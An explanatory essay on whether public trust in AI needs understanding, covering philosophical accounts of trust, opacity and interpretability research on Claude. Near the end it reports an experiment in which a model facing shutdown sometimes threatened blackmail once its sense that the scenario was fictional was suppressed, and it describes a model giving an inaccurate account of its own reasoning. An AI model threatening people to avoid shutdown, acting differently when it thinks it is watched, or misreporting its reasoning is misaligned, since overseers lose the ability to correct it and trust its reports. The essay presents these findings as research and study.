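# Whether public trust in AI can rest on understanding, and whether a different kind of intelligence is hard to trust

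## The question and the two arguments behind it

Public trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is the trust that people in general place in AI as their society uses it, including people who never chose to use it. A loan applicant, for example, usually hasn't chosen to have a bank's software score the application, and may not know that the software exists. Much of the debate about public trust concerns understanding. Many people hold that the public will trust AI, or should trust it, only once people understand how it works.

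An obvious difficulty is that people trust many machines they do not understand. Bastiman (2022), in a trade blog on explainable AI, points out that passengers use planes and trains without knowing in detail how they work, because they trust the people and processes that keep them safe. One reason AI might be different is that engineers do understand aircraft, since they designed the parts and can say what each is for. Nobody understands modern AI in quite that way, because of how developers build it.

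### How developers build a machine learning system

Conventional software consists of instructions that a programmer wrote. If a bank's program refuses every applicant whose debts exceed half their income, somebody wrote that rule, and people can find, read and change it. The 19th-century computing pioneer Ada Lovelace thought that a machine could only do what people knew how to order it to do. Cristianini (2023), in *To understand AI’s problems look at the shortcuts taken to create it*, contrasts her view with the example of AlphaGo, a program that in 2016 could beat all its creators at the board game Go.

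In machine learning, developers write a general procedure for learning and run it on a large body of examples until it has adjusted the system's numerical settings to fit them, rather than writing the rule themselves. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science with over 100 expert contributors, describe deep learning, the form of machine learning that underlies today's general-purpose systems. Data pass through layers of simple processing units, which engineers call neurons by loose analogy with the brain. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight or parameter. When the network gives a wrong output in training, an algorithm shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and it repeats this process over an immense number of examples. In a network for images, the early layers may come to respond to edges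 and basic shapes and the deeper ones to faces or objects, though no engineer specified those features.

A large language model is a machine learning system that developers train on text, and it is the basis of today's chatbots and agents (programs that carry out tasks over many steps, for instance by operating a computer). In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in a text. Given the words "The capital of France is", an untrained model assigns roughly equal probability to every word in its vocabulary. The training algorithm compares this prediction with the word that came next in the text and adjusts the model's weights to make "Paris" slightly more probable. Bengio and colleagues say this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers train the model further on selected examples and reward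 it for outputs that people prefer, or that a program can check, such as correct mathematics. Finally, they connect the model to other software, such as a chat window, filters for harmful content and web access.

The claim that "nobody writes the rules" needs a qualification, because developers do write guidance. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) use more than eighty pages of ordinary prose to describe how the AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave. They generally prefer cultivating judgement to imposing strict rules, though they concede that strict rules would be more predictable and make violations easier to spot. Training on the document influences Claude's weights, but they warn that the model's behaviour might not always match what the document says.

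Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) acknowledges that models develop their own strategies during training, and that their developers don't understand how the models do most of what they do. For example, the researchers traced how Claude adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. Nobody had designed this method. When a user asks Claude how it got the answer, it instead describes the schoolbook method of carrying the one. At the time, tracing even a short prompt took a few hours of human effort and captured only a fraction of the computation. This problem is usually called opacity, meaning that a person cannot know or follow the steps that led a system to its output.

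### Bailey's essay

The clearest popular statement of the worry is Mark Bailey's essay *How Can We Trust AI If We Don't Know How It Works* (2023). Bailey chairs cyber intelligence and data science at the National Intelligence University in the United States. The essay first appeared as *Why humans can't trust AI* in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, and Scientific American reprinted it that October.

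Bailey argues that trust has two ingredients. The first is predictability. Trusting people partly means being able to anticipate what they will do, and trust shrinks when they do something else. The second is normative, in that people expect others to act as they should. Humans can provide both because they share the experience of being human and can see what others do. AI systems, he argues, provide neither. The most powerful ones have trillions of parameters, and nobody can find the reason for a decision by reading them. There is also no reliable way to make these systems' choices match human expectations, a difficulty researchers call the alignment problem.

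Bailey's example is a self-driving car. A child runs into the road, and the car must either hit the child or swerve and perhaps injure its passengers. A human driver would also find the choice hard, but could explain it afterwards in terms that other people recognise, and Bailey thinks such explanations support trust. The self-driving car's passengers get no such explanation, and they cannot assume that its software has anything like the instinct that would lead most drivers to avoid the child. Bailey calls AI "alien" and concludes that, if trustworthiness requires predictability and norms, AI "fundamentally lacks the qualities that would make it worthy of trust". He hopes that research will change this before systems in electricity grids and armed forces act too fast for anyone to step in. He thinks keeping a human in the loop is a good first step, but one that may not last.

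Some of the essay's factual claims are disputable. He held that AI, unlike people, does not adjust its behaviour to how others perceive it. Post-training on human preferences does roughly this, though developers make the adjustment during training, whereas an embarrassed person makes it on the spot. Chatbots also now give reasons when asked, although the addition example suggests that these reasons may be worth little.

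A blog post, *Why humans can't trust humans* (2023), challenges the essay's reasoning by repeating it nearly line by line with "humans" in place of "AI". Brains also have trillions of connections, nobody can look into a driver's head to find out why they swerved, and the driver's explanation may be a rationalisation. If opacity ruled out trust, nobody could trust anybody. Nick Chater and Simon Myers make the same point more seriously in an article for Warwick Business School. People cannot inspect each other's neural circuits and often invent plausible reasons for what they did, but they still get along by questioning one another and checking the answers for consistency.

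The parody is convincing about opacity but much less so about shared experience. In the original, humans are largely predictable to other humans, but the parodist can say only that "some humans" are, which is true but proves much less. In the Warwick Business School article, Chater and Myers grant outright that people trust each other partly because they share a cognitive architecture, an evolutionary history and the same kind of bodily experience.

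The essay combines two complaints, that AI is opaque and that it is strange, which need separate arguments because either can be true without the other. Another person's brain is opaque to us but not alien. A chess program with hand-written rules is nothing like a human player, yet its programmer could in principle explain every move.

### The argument from understanding

The complaint about opacity, with its steps spelled out, becomes this:

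1. Justified trust needs grounds for expecting good behaviour.
2. Only an understanding of how a thing works supplies such grounds.
3. The public cannot understand machine learning systems.
4. So the public cannot justifiably trust them.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. The conclusion concerns what would justify trust, and it could be true even in a country where everybody loved AI. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review of the psychology by Everett, Claessens and colleagues, separates why people trust machines from whether they should, and distinguishes between trust, trustworthiness and trusting behaviour. The loan applicant shows why behaviour has to be treated separately. She submits to the bank's software because she needs the loan, so her submitting is not evidence that she trusts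 the software or that it deserves her trust.

People who link trust to understanding often confuse whether people will trust a system with whether they should. Kara, writing for the ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, says that people who can understand how a system works are more likely to trust its decisions. That is a prediction about attitudes, and it might hold even if the understanding gave people no better grounds for trust. Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, a guidebook for designers, comes closer to justification. It recommends giving users a clear picture of a system's capabilities and limits, so that they can tell when to rely on it and when to use their own judgement. But knowing what a system can do is much less than understanding how it works.

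The premise that trust needs grounds is hard to deny, though philosophers dispute whether "trust" is the right word for an attitude to software. Giubilini, for example, thinks that people can only rely on tools, as a climber relies on a rope. The claim that only understanding supplies the grounds is much easier to challenge, since airline passengers seem to have grounds without it. Askell and colleagues write that the trust people place in a person or system usually matches "our insight into their intentions and abilities", and they allow that this insight may come from direct checks, a track record, or both. A defender of the argument can reply that a track record covers only the conditions it comes from. We use what we know of human nature to judge how people will act in new conditions, but it is unclear what we could use for a machine learning system.

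The implications of the claim that the public cannot understand these systems depend largely on why it cannot. If people lack the training, courses and patient explanation might help, or people could rely on experts' understanding, as they do with aircraft. If nobody understands the systems, public education cannot solve the problem until research catches up, and Anthropic's admission suggests that this was largely the situation in 2025. Legge (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, draws the usual contrast between human reasoning, which others can examine, and layers of computation that may be difficult to interpret, and reports on researchers there who are building tools to explain AI decisions. If such tools succeeded completely, experts would understand AI systems as engineers understand aircraft, but most of the public would still rely on the experts' understanding, as airline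 passengers do.

### The argument from difference

Strangeness gives a longer argument, and one about psychology:

1. People judge whom to trust by a common sense that they formed on other people.
2. Machine learning differs fundamentally from human thinking.
3. So this common sense misjudges machine learning systems.
4. People find it hard to trust what they cannot judge in this way.
5. So people find AI hard to trust.

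"Common sense" here means the everyday ability to predict what others will do by attributing beliefs, wants and skills to them, which philosophers call folk psychology. If a new colleague writes a fluent memo on a point of law, her readers infer that she knows the law, would notice an absurd citation, and would be ashamed to invent one. The inference mostly works because those traits tend to occur together in people, but they may not in AI systems. Bengio and colleagues describe the abilities of leading systems in early 2026 as "jagged", meaning that the same system could answer expert-level science questions and fail to count the objects in a picture.

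Many people believe that machine learning differs fundamentally from human thinking, and Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, has argued for this view at length. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has brought similar language to wider audiences. The published introduction to his Beijing talk, *AI and the Paradox of Trust* (Harari, 2025), includes the question of how anyone could trust "an unknown alien intelligence". Askell and colleagues are more guarded. They call Claude a novel kind of entity that can run as many copies at once and can lack lasting memory, but they add that it may be humanlike in many ways because it emerged mostly from a record of human experience. They are describing their own product, and they say they are unsure what it is. Still, their description shows a weakness in the word "fundamentally", since a system might work quite unlike a brain and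 behave much like a person. We apply everyday common sense to behaviour, so a difference in the machinery would mislead us only where it affects what the system does.

The argument also has a gap at a later step, where it moves from the claim that common sense *misjudges* AI to the claim that people *cannot judge* AI. These claims differ, because someone who misjudges a stranger has still formed a judgement, perhaps a very confident one.

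The gap matters because "hard to trust" has two meanings. A nervous flyer finds aircraft hard to trust because she cannot bring herself to do it. A charming swindler is easy to trust, but hard to trust only as much as he deserves. If AI is hard to trust in the first sense, people will trust it too little and turn down systems that would have served them well. If it is hard to trust in the second, their trust will be misplaced and they will follow systems that are wrong. According to Google PAIR's guidebook, researchers have found both suspicion of software ("algorithm aversion") and over-trusting.

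Bailey expects people to trust AI too little, as the nervous flyer does a plane, since he describes AI's strangeness as a barrier to trust. Mark Stefik, who led work on explainable AI at the research company PARC, agreed that machines do not think like people but expected too much trust, as with the swindler. He told IT Pro that people who see a system do the right thing typically overestimate its competence because they assume that it thinks as they do and has common sense. This is a practitioner's impression, and he cited no measurements in the interview, but it shows how one premise can lead to opposite forecasts. People have to notice AI's strangeness to be put off by it, and overlook it to be misled in the way Stefik describes. The same person could do both, refusing a ride in a self-driving car and then believing whatever a chatbot tells her about the accident statistics. The two problems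 need different remedies, because reassurance would help with the car but make her overconfidence in the chatbot worse.

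## What it means to trust a machine

Philosophers disagree about whether people can trust a self-driving car or a chatbot, or can only rely on it. If trusting something means expecting it to care about us, many people who say they trust AI are mistaken about what AI is. If trusting it means no longer checking what it does, they may be right that they trust it, but that doesn't show that they should have stopped checking.

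### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

Relying on a person or thing means acting on the assumption that it will do what is needed. This doesn't require certainty. The philosopher Richard Holton, quoted on this point in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, thinks that relying on something to happen only requires planning around it. A commuter who leaves home too late to walk is relying on the bus, whatever she thinks of the bus company.

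Trust is an attitude a person holds, while trustworthiness is a property of the person or thing they trust. Either can exist without the other. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) gives the example of Zholia Alemi, who worked as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her even though she was not trustworthy.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls trust "justified" when it rests on good evidence and "well-grounded" when the trusted person really is trustworthy. Alemi's patients may have had justified trust that was not well-grounded. The opposite could happen with AI if a medical system worked well but its users had no good reason to think so. The argument from understanding is about justification, so proof that a system works would refute it only if the public could know about the proof.

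Most philosophers think trust is reliance plus what Katherine Hawley calls an "extra factor", and they look for this factor in how people react when things go wrong. Annette Baier, whose 1986 paper shaped the modern debate, observed that people can feel betrayed by someone they trusted, but only disappointed by someone they merely relied on. On Baier's view, an alarm clock that fails to ring can disappoint its owner but can't betray its owner.

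Some theorists leave out the extra factor and say we trust people whenever we think the risk of relying on them is low. Karen Jones calls these "risk-assessment" views. They extend easily to machines, but critics object that they erase the difference between trust and reliance.

### What trust adds to reliance

Baier thought that goodwill distinguishes trust from mere reliance. When we trust people, we rely on them to act well because they care about us, or about what we have left in their care. Jones developed this idea in 1996. On her early account, trust is optimism about another person's goodwill and competence, and the expectation that this person will be moved by the thought that we are counting on them.

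Goodwill explains trust between friends better than trust between strangers. Onora O'Neill pointed out that a patient may trust a doctor for her professionalism without expecting any goodwill. Holton added that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill but doesn't trust the victim. Jones eventually gave up the goodwill account of trust, because a notion of goodwill broad enough to cover all the cases meant little more than "some positive motive".

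Hawley replaced goodwill with commitment. On her account, to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. Their motives don't matter. The commitment may be unspoken or unwelcome, or may come with a job. Hawley imagines that her partner comes to rely on her to cook dinner every night. If she has never taken this on, he isn't entitled to feel betrayed when she doesn't cook. Her account also explains how we can distrust a careless person without supposing that he wishes us harm.

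Andrew Kirton offers a counterexample. An enlisted sailor, struggling in the water after his ship sank, trusted the navy rescuers to ignore their duty to save the officers first, because the officers were relatively safe in lifeboats. The rescuers saved the officers first, and he felt betrayed. If he did trust them, he trusted them to break a commitment.

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, C. Thi Nguyen describes a form of trust in which we rely on something while putting its reliability out of mind. This trust requires neither goodwill nor commitment. Someone who trusts in this way is disposed to accept immediately that the thing will perform, and to turn aside doubts about accepting this. Strong enough evidence can still overturn the attitude. I can trust my phone's calendar in this way, and go to the place listed for an appointment without wondering whether the entry is right.

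Nguyen's main example is a climbing rope. A novice halfway up a wall already relies on the rope for her life, but she keeps testing it and telling herself it will hold. He thinks she doesn't yet trust it. The climbing coach Arno Ilgner has beginners jump off just above their last anchor point, over and over, until they are bored. Many of them knew from the start that modern ropes don't break in normal use. The practice turns this knowledge into a confidence that no longer takes up attention.

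The same thing happens with people. After another driver hit him head-on, Nguyen thought no worse of drivers in general and relied on them as much as before, but he couldn't stop worrying about them. An account of trust based only on goodwill or commitment would leave out his lost ability to rely on other drivers without worrying.

He also thinks that objects can betray us, though not in a way that deserves moral blame. A collapsing bookshelf is annoying, but steering that fails without warning is worse, because the driver had made the car part of how she acts. Its failure is more like a failure of her own hand or memory. Many philosophers have told him that talk of being "betrayed by the ground" sounds bizarre. His account holds even if they are right about the word, because anxious reliance and settled reliance are different states whatever we call them. He offers it as an account of one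 form of trust, not as a replacement for the others.

### Whether people can trust AI at all

On the goodwill account, machines cannot be trusted, because something without a will cannot have goodwill. Mark Ryan gave a fuller version of this argument in 2020, which Durán and Pozzi describe. He argues that if trust depends on the trusted party's motives, AI cannot be trusted because it has none. If trust means holding the other party to what it ought to do, AI still cannot be trusted, because it cannot bear responsibility or take blame. AI can be trusted if trust is only a calculation that something will perform as expected, but Ryan thinks this is just reliance. In his view, people who talk of trusting AI either treat software as a person or make the word "trust" meaningless. He recommends replacing the phrase "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI" or dropping it.

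The computer scientist Joanna Bryson also raises a moral worry. She argues that companies will try to escape liability by blaming their software's supposed autonomy, and that talk of trusting AI helps them do it.

In one reply, Georg Starke and colleagues defend trust in AI by crediting it with a minimal kind of agency. They compare AI to the Berlin key, which influences how residents behave because they cannot take it out of the lock without locking the door. But agency that even a key can have is too minimal to support blame. Today's AI agents have a better claim to agency than a key does, but pursuing a goal does not make them answerable for the results.

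Andrea Ferrario and colleagues say that a physician moves from reliance to "simple trust" when she has tested a system enough to stop monitoring it. Durán and Pozzi ask why stopping monitoring should turn reliance into something more. Nguyen offers at least a partial answer. When we trust something, we resist doubting it and can build it into our own thinking.

Other philosophers look for the extra factor in the people behind the system. Philip Nickel thinks a physician can trust an AI system by giving it some of her discretion and expecting it to work as it should, while its designers bear the moral obligation. Margit Sutrop goes further and says that trust in AI is really trust in the people and institutions that develop and use it. This view suits a society that wants someone to hold responsible, but Durán and Pozzi object that designers cannot always foresee what a learning system will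 do. The old climbing rope raises a similar difficulty. A climber deciding whether to use it needs to know what has happened to that particular rope, and she can't learn this from the manufacturer's good intentions.

Tallant (2019), in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn’t*, argues that people do trust ladders to hold their weight, so philosophers who define trust as something only people can receive have left out real cases. But he thinks this trust is a mistake, because it credits the ladder with agency it lacks. Nguyen agrees that people trust objects, but doesn't think they are confused when they do.

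Studying how people use the word "trust" probably won't settle the dispute, since they speak of trusting both their friends and their phones. It may be more useful to ask which concept of trust would serve us best. A narrow concept, which covers only people and perhaps organisations, makes it harder for a company to shift blame onto its software. But its supporters tend to overlook that if people can't trust an algorithm, they can't distrust one either. They can only decline to rely on it, so someone who has no choice about an algorithm is left with very little to say against it.

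Either concept works as long as speakers know which one they are using. Problems arise when a company calls a system trustworthy because it did well in tests, and the public takes this to mean the system is on their side. That is a good reason for speakers to say which sense they mean, but I don't think it justifies giving up the wider sense.

### Trust between knowledge and ignorance

In the early twentieth century, the German sociologist Georg Simmel placed trust between knowledge and ignorance. Someone who knew everything about another person would have no need to trust him, and someone who knew nothing could not reasonably do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the similar point that we wouldn't need trust if we had a guarantee.

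An engineer who could work out in advance everything a system would do would no longer need to trust it. People who argue that trust should rest on understanding must therefore mean partial understanding. The open question is how much understanding trust needs, and of what. A climber can know that sharp edges and long use weaken a rope without knowing any polymer chemistry. With that knowledge she can judge when to stop trusting the rope, which may be more useful to her than a good deal of chemistry.

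Simmel's claim holds less well for trust as an unquestioning attitude. Ilgner's beginners had excellent evidence about their ropes but still had to learn to trust them, because nobody can climb well while going over the evidence. Even when knowledge makes it unnecessary to take a chance on something, our attention is too limited to keep reviewing what we know.

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann distinguished familiarity, confidence and trust, which people don't separate in everyday speech. Familiarity is the background of ordinary life that we take for granted. Confidence is expecting things to go on as usual without seriously considering an alternative. Most people, for example, leave home each morning without a weapon and don't think of this as a decision. Trust involves knowingly choosing to take a risk, such as hiring a babysitter or buying a used car. People blame something outside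 themselves when their confidence is disappointed, but they may regret their own decision when their trust is.

Luhmann and Nguyen use the word "trust" in nearly opposite ways. In Luhmann's sense, the novice who weighs the danger and decides to jump trusts the rope, though Nguyen says she is still learning to trust it. Nguyen's model of trust is the expert who never thinks about the rope, an attitude closer to what Luhmann calls confidence. People with either attitude could answer "yes" when a survey asks whether they trust AI.

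### Four cases

The table applies the three accounts of the extra factor to four cases.

| Case | Goodwill | Commitment | Unquestioning attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| A climbing rope | Reliance only | Reliance only | Trust, once the climber stops worrying |
| An unknown surgeon | Trust, if the patient counts on the surgeon's goodwill | Trust, if the patient believes the surgeon will do her job | Trust, if the patient stops worrying |
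| A chatbot that gives medical advice | Reliance only, unless it has a will | Reliance on the chatbot, possibly trust in the company | Trust, if the user acts without checking |
| A benefits algorithm that a person never chose | Reliance only | Reliance on the algorithm, possibly trust in the benefits office | Depends on whether the person knows about it |

The surgeon is the only one of the four whom a person can trust on every account. The commitment account fits her best, because the patient has never met her and knows nothing of her feelings, but knows that surgeons take on certain duties. The patient also depends on medical schools, licensing bodies and the hospital, which belong to what the sociologist Anthony Giddens called expert systems. These systems can fail to catch an impostor, as Alemi's patients found. A patient who chose the operation knowing the risks also trusts the surgeon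 in Luhmann's sense, while one who arrived unconscious depends on her without having any attitude to her.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he can take two medicines together, and follows its answer. The answer may have been kind, but developers train chatbots to produce outputs people prefer, so a kind tone is poor evidence of goodwill. The company behind the chatbot can make commitments, but if it tells him in its terms of use not to treat the answers as medical advice, it has declined to make the commitment he needs.

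He may still have stopped questioning the chatbot, and this is where he differs most from the experienced climber. She would know if her rope failed, and she came to trust it after it had held in many falls. Bad advice about medicines may harm him without his ever tracing the harm to the chatbot, so a long run of apparently good answers is weaker evidence than a long run of safe falls. Nguyen warns of a new form of gullibility, in which people are too quick to build technology into their thinking. He adds that a service such as Google Search can change how it works without its users' knowledge. A chatbot can change in the same way when its developer replaces the underlying model.

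Suppose a benefits office uses an algorithm to set a woman's payments. If she does not know the algorithm exists, she depends on it but neither trusts nor distrusts it. She may well trust the office, which has a commitment to pay her what the law allows. Luhmann would call this confidence rather than trust, since she has no other office to go to. He thought confidence can turn into trust when people become able to avoid a relationship, so a right to have a human official decide her case instead would give her a choice.

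If the woman learns about the algorithm and comes to distrust it, she still has to rely on it. This fits poorly with Hawley's definition of distrust as *not* relying on someone who we think has a commitment. Nguyen equates distrust with active questioning, which describes her better, because she can check every payment while still depending on the algorithm.

### Which kind of trust each question concerns

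Whether justified trust needs understanding depends first on whether justified reliance does. Durán and Pozzi find that everyone who defends trust in AI requires the system to be reliable, whatever else they require, so someone with no grounds for relying on a system has no grounds for trusting it in a richer sense. The main alternative to understanding as a basis for reliance is reliabilism about computers, the view that a good enough record of testing can justify belief in a system's results even if nobody can follow its steps.

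Research on what makes people trust AI uses the word "trust" in more than one sense. Some experiments measure reliance by counting how often people follow a system's advice. Others measure an attitude by asking people to rate their trust, usually without specifying which attitude they mean. Surveys that compare people's knowledge of AI with their trust in it have the same ambiguity, and their questions about AI in society often concern something closer to what Luhmann calls confidence.

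The argument from difference uses "trust" in two senses. The claim that common sense misjudges AI is about reliance, specifically whether people can predict when a system will fail. The claim that people distrust what does not think as they do is about whether they can stop questioning it, and perhaps whether they can see it as having goodwill. Trust that rests on institutions fits Hawley's account most closely, since a hospital or a benefits office can make a commitment and break it.

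## What it means to understand a machine learning system

The claim that trust should rest on understanding is hard to test until someone says what people would have to understand. Someone who claims to understand a bank's loan software might mean that they know roughly how developers build such systems, that they know why it turned down a particular applicant, that they can predict what it will do with the next one, or that they can follow the calculation inside it. A person can have any one of these kinds of understanding without the other three.

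### Four people and one refused loan

Suppose a bank's machine learning system refuses Maria a loan. Her nephew, who has taken a course on AI, knows that developers trained the system on records of past loans, adjusting its weights until its scores matched which borrowers had repaid. He understands in outline how such systems are made, but he doesn't know why this one refused his aunt. He also couldn't predict its next decision or follow its calculations.

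Maria knows why the bank refused her a loan. The bank wrote that she would have got it if she hadn't missed two credit card payments in the spring, and we can suppose that this is true. But she may not know that the bank uses machine learning, and she can't predict what the system would do with her neighbour, who also missed two payments but earns twice as much.

A loan broker who has sent the bank hundreds of applications is good at predicting its system's decisions. She has noticed that the system nearly always refuses people who moved house in the past year. But she doesn't know whether the move itself counts against them or something that often goes with it, such as a new job, so she can't tell them why it refused them.

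Finally, an auditor has all the system's weights and a record of every step it took with Maria's application, but none of the numbers are labeled. He can repeat the arithmetic and confirm the score. He doesn't know which number stood for the missed payments or how the developers arrived at the weights, and he has to run the system to find out what it would do with another applicant.

Developers of large neural networks start from much the same position as the auditor. They have every weight, but no labels for what happens between the input and the output. The auditor's ability may seem too limited to count as understanding. If he could follow the calculation in steps that meant something to him, he would usually also learn why Maria was unsuccessful.

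A person can understand why a system produced an outcome without knowing its internal workings. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (Vaassen, 2022) calls a system opaque to a person to the extent that she is not in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes. Roughly, one thing causally explains another if changing the first, while leaving other causes alone, tends to change the second. Someone can know that moving a volume switch makes the music louder without knowing anything about the electronics. We accept such explanations from people, too. A hiring committee may write that a candidate's references were unconvincing, and we don't expect it to describe what happened in its members' brains.

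Vaassen wants such explanations mainly so that people can plan their lives, rather than so that they can trust the system. Even a reliable and fair system can leave people unable to plan if they don't know what affects its decisions. Maria can make her card payments on time and apply again, but the broker's clients don't know what to change because they know only that the bank will probably refuse them.

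### Where opacity comes from

Much of the philosophical debate about opacity starts from the definition in Humphreys (2009), *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she doesn't know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time. It is *essentially* opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all. Supplying the missing information can end ordinary opacity but not essential opacity. Humphreys thinks most computer simulations in science are essentially opaque to humans, because they run through so many steps so fast that no person or group could check them all.

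Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that it isn't clear which elements are relevant. A simulation no longer counts as opaque if we divide it into a few large steps, because scientists can know something about each of them. Nobody can know all the steps if we divide it into single additions, but it is doubtful that every addition matters. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

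His version suits machine learning better, because a developer can look up any weight in her own model and be no closer to knowing why it gave a particular answer. Humphreys himself quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a similar problem. A computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water would produce "a mountain of computer tape" in which nobody could recognise turbulence or temperature.

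In 2016 Jenna Burrell, who studies the social side of technology, distinguished three sources of opacity in machine learning. The first is secrecy, when a company or government doesn't tell people that it uses a system or how the system works. The second is lack of training, since most people can't read code or follow the mathematics. The third is a mismatch between the mathematics and human reasoning. Machine learning adjusts a huge number of quantities together, while people reason with a few factors at a time and want each to mean something. Vaassen, who draws on Burrell's distinction, says that because of machine learning even the top experts may not understand an algorithm in full detail.

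Teaching the public could remove only the opacity that comes from lack of training. If Maria's bank keeps its system secret, a course won't help her. She needs a letter from the bank, or a law that requires one. If the system is a large neural network, her nephew could take a doctorate in machine learning and still be unable to say what most of its weights do. Publishing the weights would end the secrecy, but it wouldn't help him much because the mismatch between the network's workings and human reasoning would remain. *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* (Alvarado, 2021) goes further and argues that some opacity in machine learning doesn't come from the limitations of the people trying to understand it. If this is right, improving people's abilities wouldn't remove that opacity.

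Teaching can still give many people the rough knowledge the nephew has, and it may help them understand a reason when a bank gives one.

### How much specialists can see

The mismatch would matter less if researchers could translate a model's calculations into steps with a human meaning. This work, called interpretability, has gone furthest with models that do only simple tasks. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a model to add six-digit whole numbers and worked out the algorithms it had learned. They then copied the trained model into a larger one, which after further training also used the addition components for subtraction.

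A commercial language model is much harder to understand. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. A single neuron typically has many unrelated functions, so labelling neurons one at a time doesn't work. They therefore built a replacement model that imitates the original with 30 million "features", units that often correspond to one recognisable thing, such as a word or a place. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of which features influenced which. The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about how Claude works. To test it, they suppressed or swapped features inside Claude and checked whether its output changed as the graph predicted.

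For example, Claude correctly completed a sentence with the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which together with features for capitals led to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, Claude answered "Sacramento".

Claude's addition of 36 and 59 shows the method in more detail. Claude uses one pathway to estimate the size of the answer and another to find its last digit. On the first, features for adding something near 57 feed into features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and these feed into a feature for a sum near 92. The second pathway is exact but ignores size. It uses a memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, the pathways give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

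Claude nevertheless said it had carried the 1. The researchers traced that conversation too and found that the same features had produced 95. By their account, Claude learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text but learns to add through a separate process of adjustment, so its explanation need not describe how it adds.

People also give false accounts of their own thinking. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) compare the addition case with experiments on "choice blindness", in which people explain choices they did not make. The comparison makes Claude seem less peculiar, but it doesn't make Claude's explanation more reliable. If a bank used a language model to score Maria's application and then asked it for a reason, the model might give a sensible one that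 had nothing to do with the score. If the bank copied this reason into its letter, Maria would wrongly think she knew why it had refused her.

Tracing can reveal things that nobody would have learned by asking Claude. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active when Claude completed a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began around 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for adding 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998 instead, which is good evidence that the feature does what they think it does.

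Other models may add differently, so an explanation of one model may not apply to another, even for simple sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a curve that circles as it climbs. They propose that the models add using a "Clock" algorithm, which works rather like turning a clock hand.

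Lindsey and colleagues also traced a case closer to Maria's, in which someone would want to know why a model gave a particular output. They described to Claude a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and asked which other symptom to check for. It suggested disturbed vision. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt never named it. When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude's most likely suggestion became a loss of appetite, which fits a rival diagnosis. They warn that this was a textbook case and doesn't show that their tools are good enough for people to trust a model's medical answers without an expert.

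The method has serious limits. The researchers got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are successes. The replacement model misses parts of the original model's computation, and nobody can interpret those missing parts. It also doesn't explain how the original selects which earlier words to draw information from. The researchers write that finding nothing dangerous in a model with this method would be only weak evidence that the model was safe.

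### Reading words inside the model

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced another method, the Jacobian lens. For each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later. The researchers calculate how a small change in one layer's activity affects the final layer. A table of such rates of change is called a Jacobian. They average the result over a thousand texts to capture each pattern's general tendency rather than its effect in one text. When applied to a running model, the lens gives a ranked list of words that a person can read. The researchers call the collection of patterns the J-space.

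Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Claude answered "8". The word "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens detected it partway through the calculation. When the researchers replaced the spider pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered "6".

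In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. It never resorted to blackmail. But before it had written anything, the lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional", and when the researchers suppressed patterns of this kind, it sometimes threatened blackmail. The suppression may have had other effects, but the experiment suggests that someone who had only seen Claude behave well in the test could have been wrong about what it would do in a situation it treated as real.

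The lens also misses a good deal. The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity, and Claude can still write fluently and answer multiple-choice questions when the researchers suppress it. The basic version of the lens can name only concepts that have a single entry in the vocabulary. It doesn't show how the concepts it lists fit together, and the researchers can't make sense of some lists. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring the J-space would be enough to catch a harmful plan, since a model might carry out a well-practised behaviour without using it.

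Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, contributed to the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues. He reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose weights are public. The replication is valuable because Anthropic's researchers were studying their own company's models. Nanda expects the lens to help auditors think of hypotheses, but to miss important things and raise false alarms. He adds that almost no interpretability technique can reliably flag everything important.

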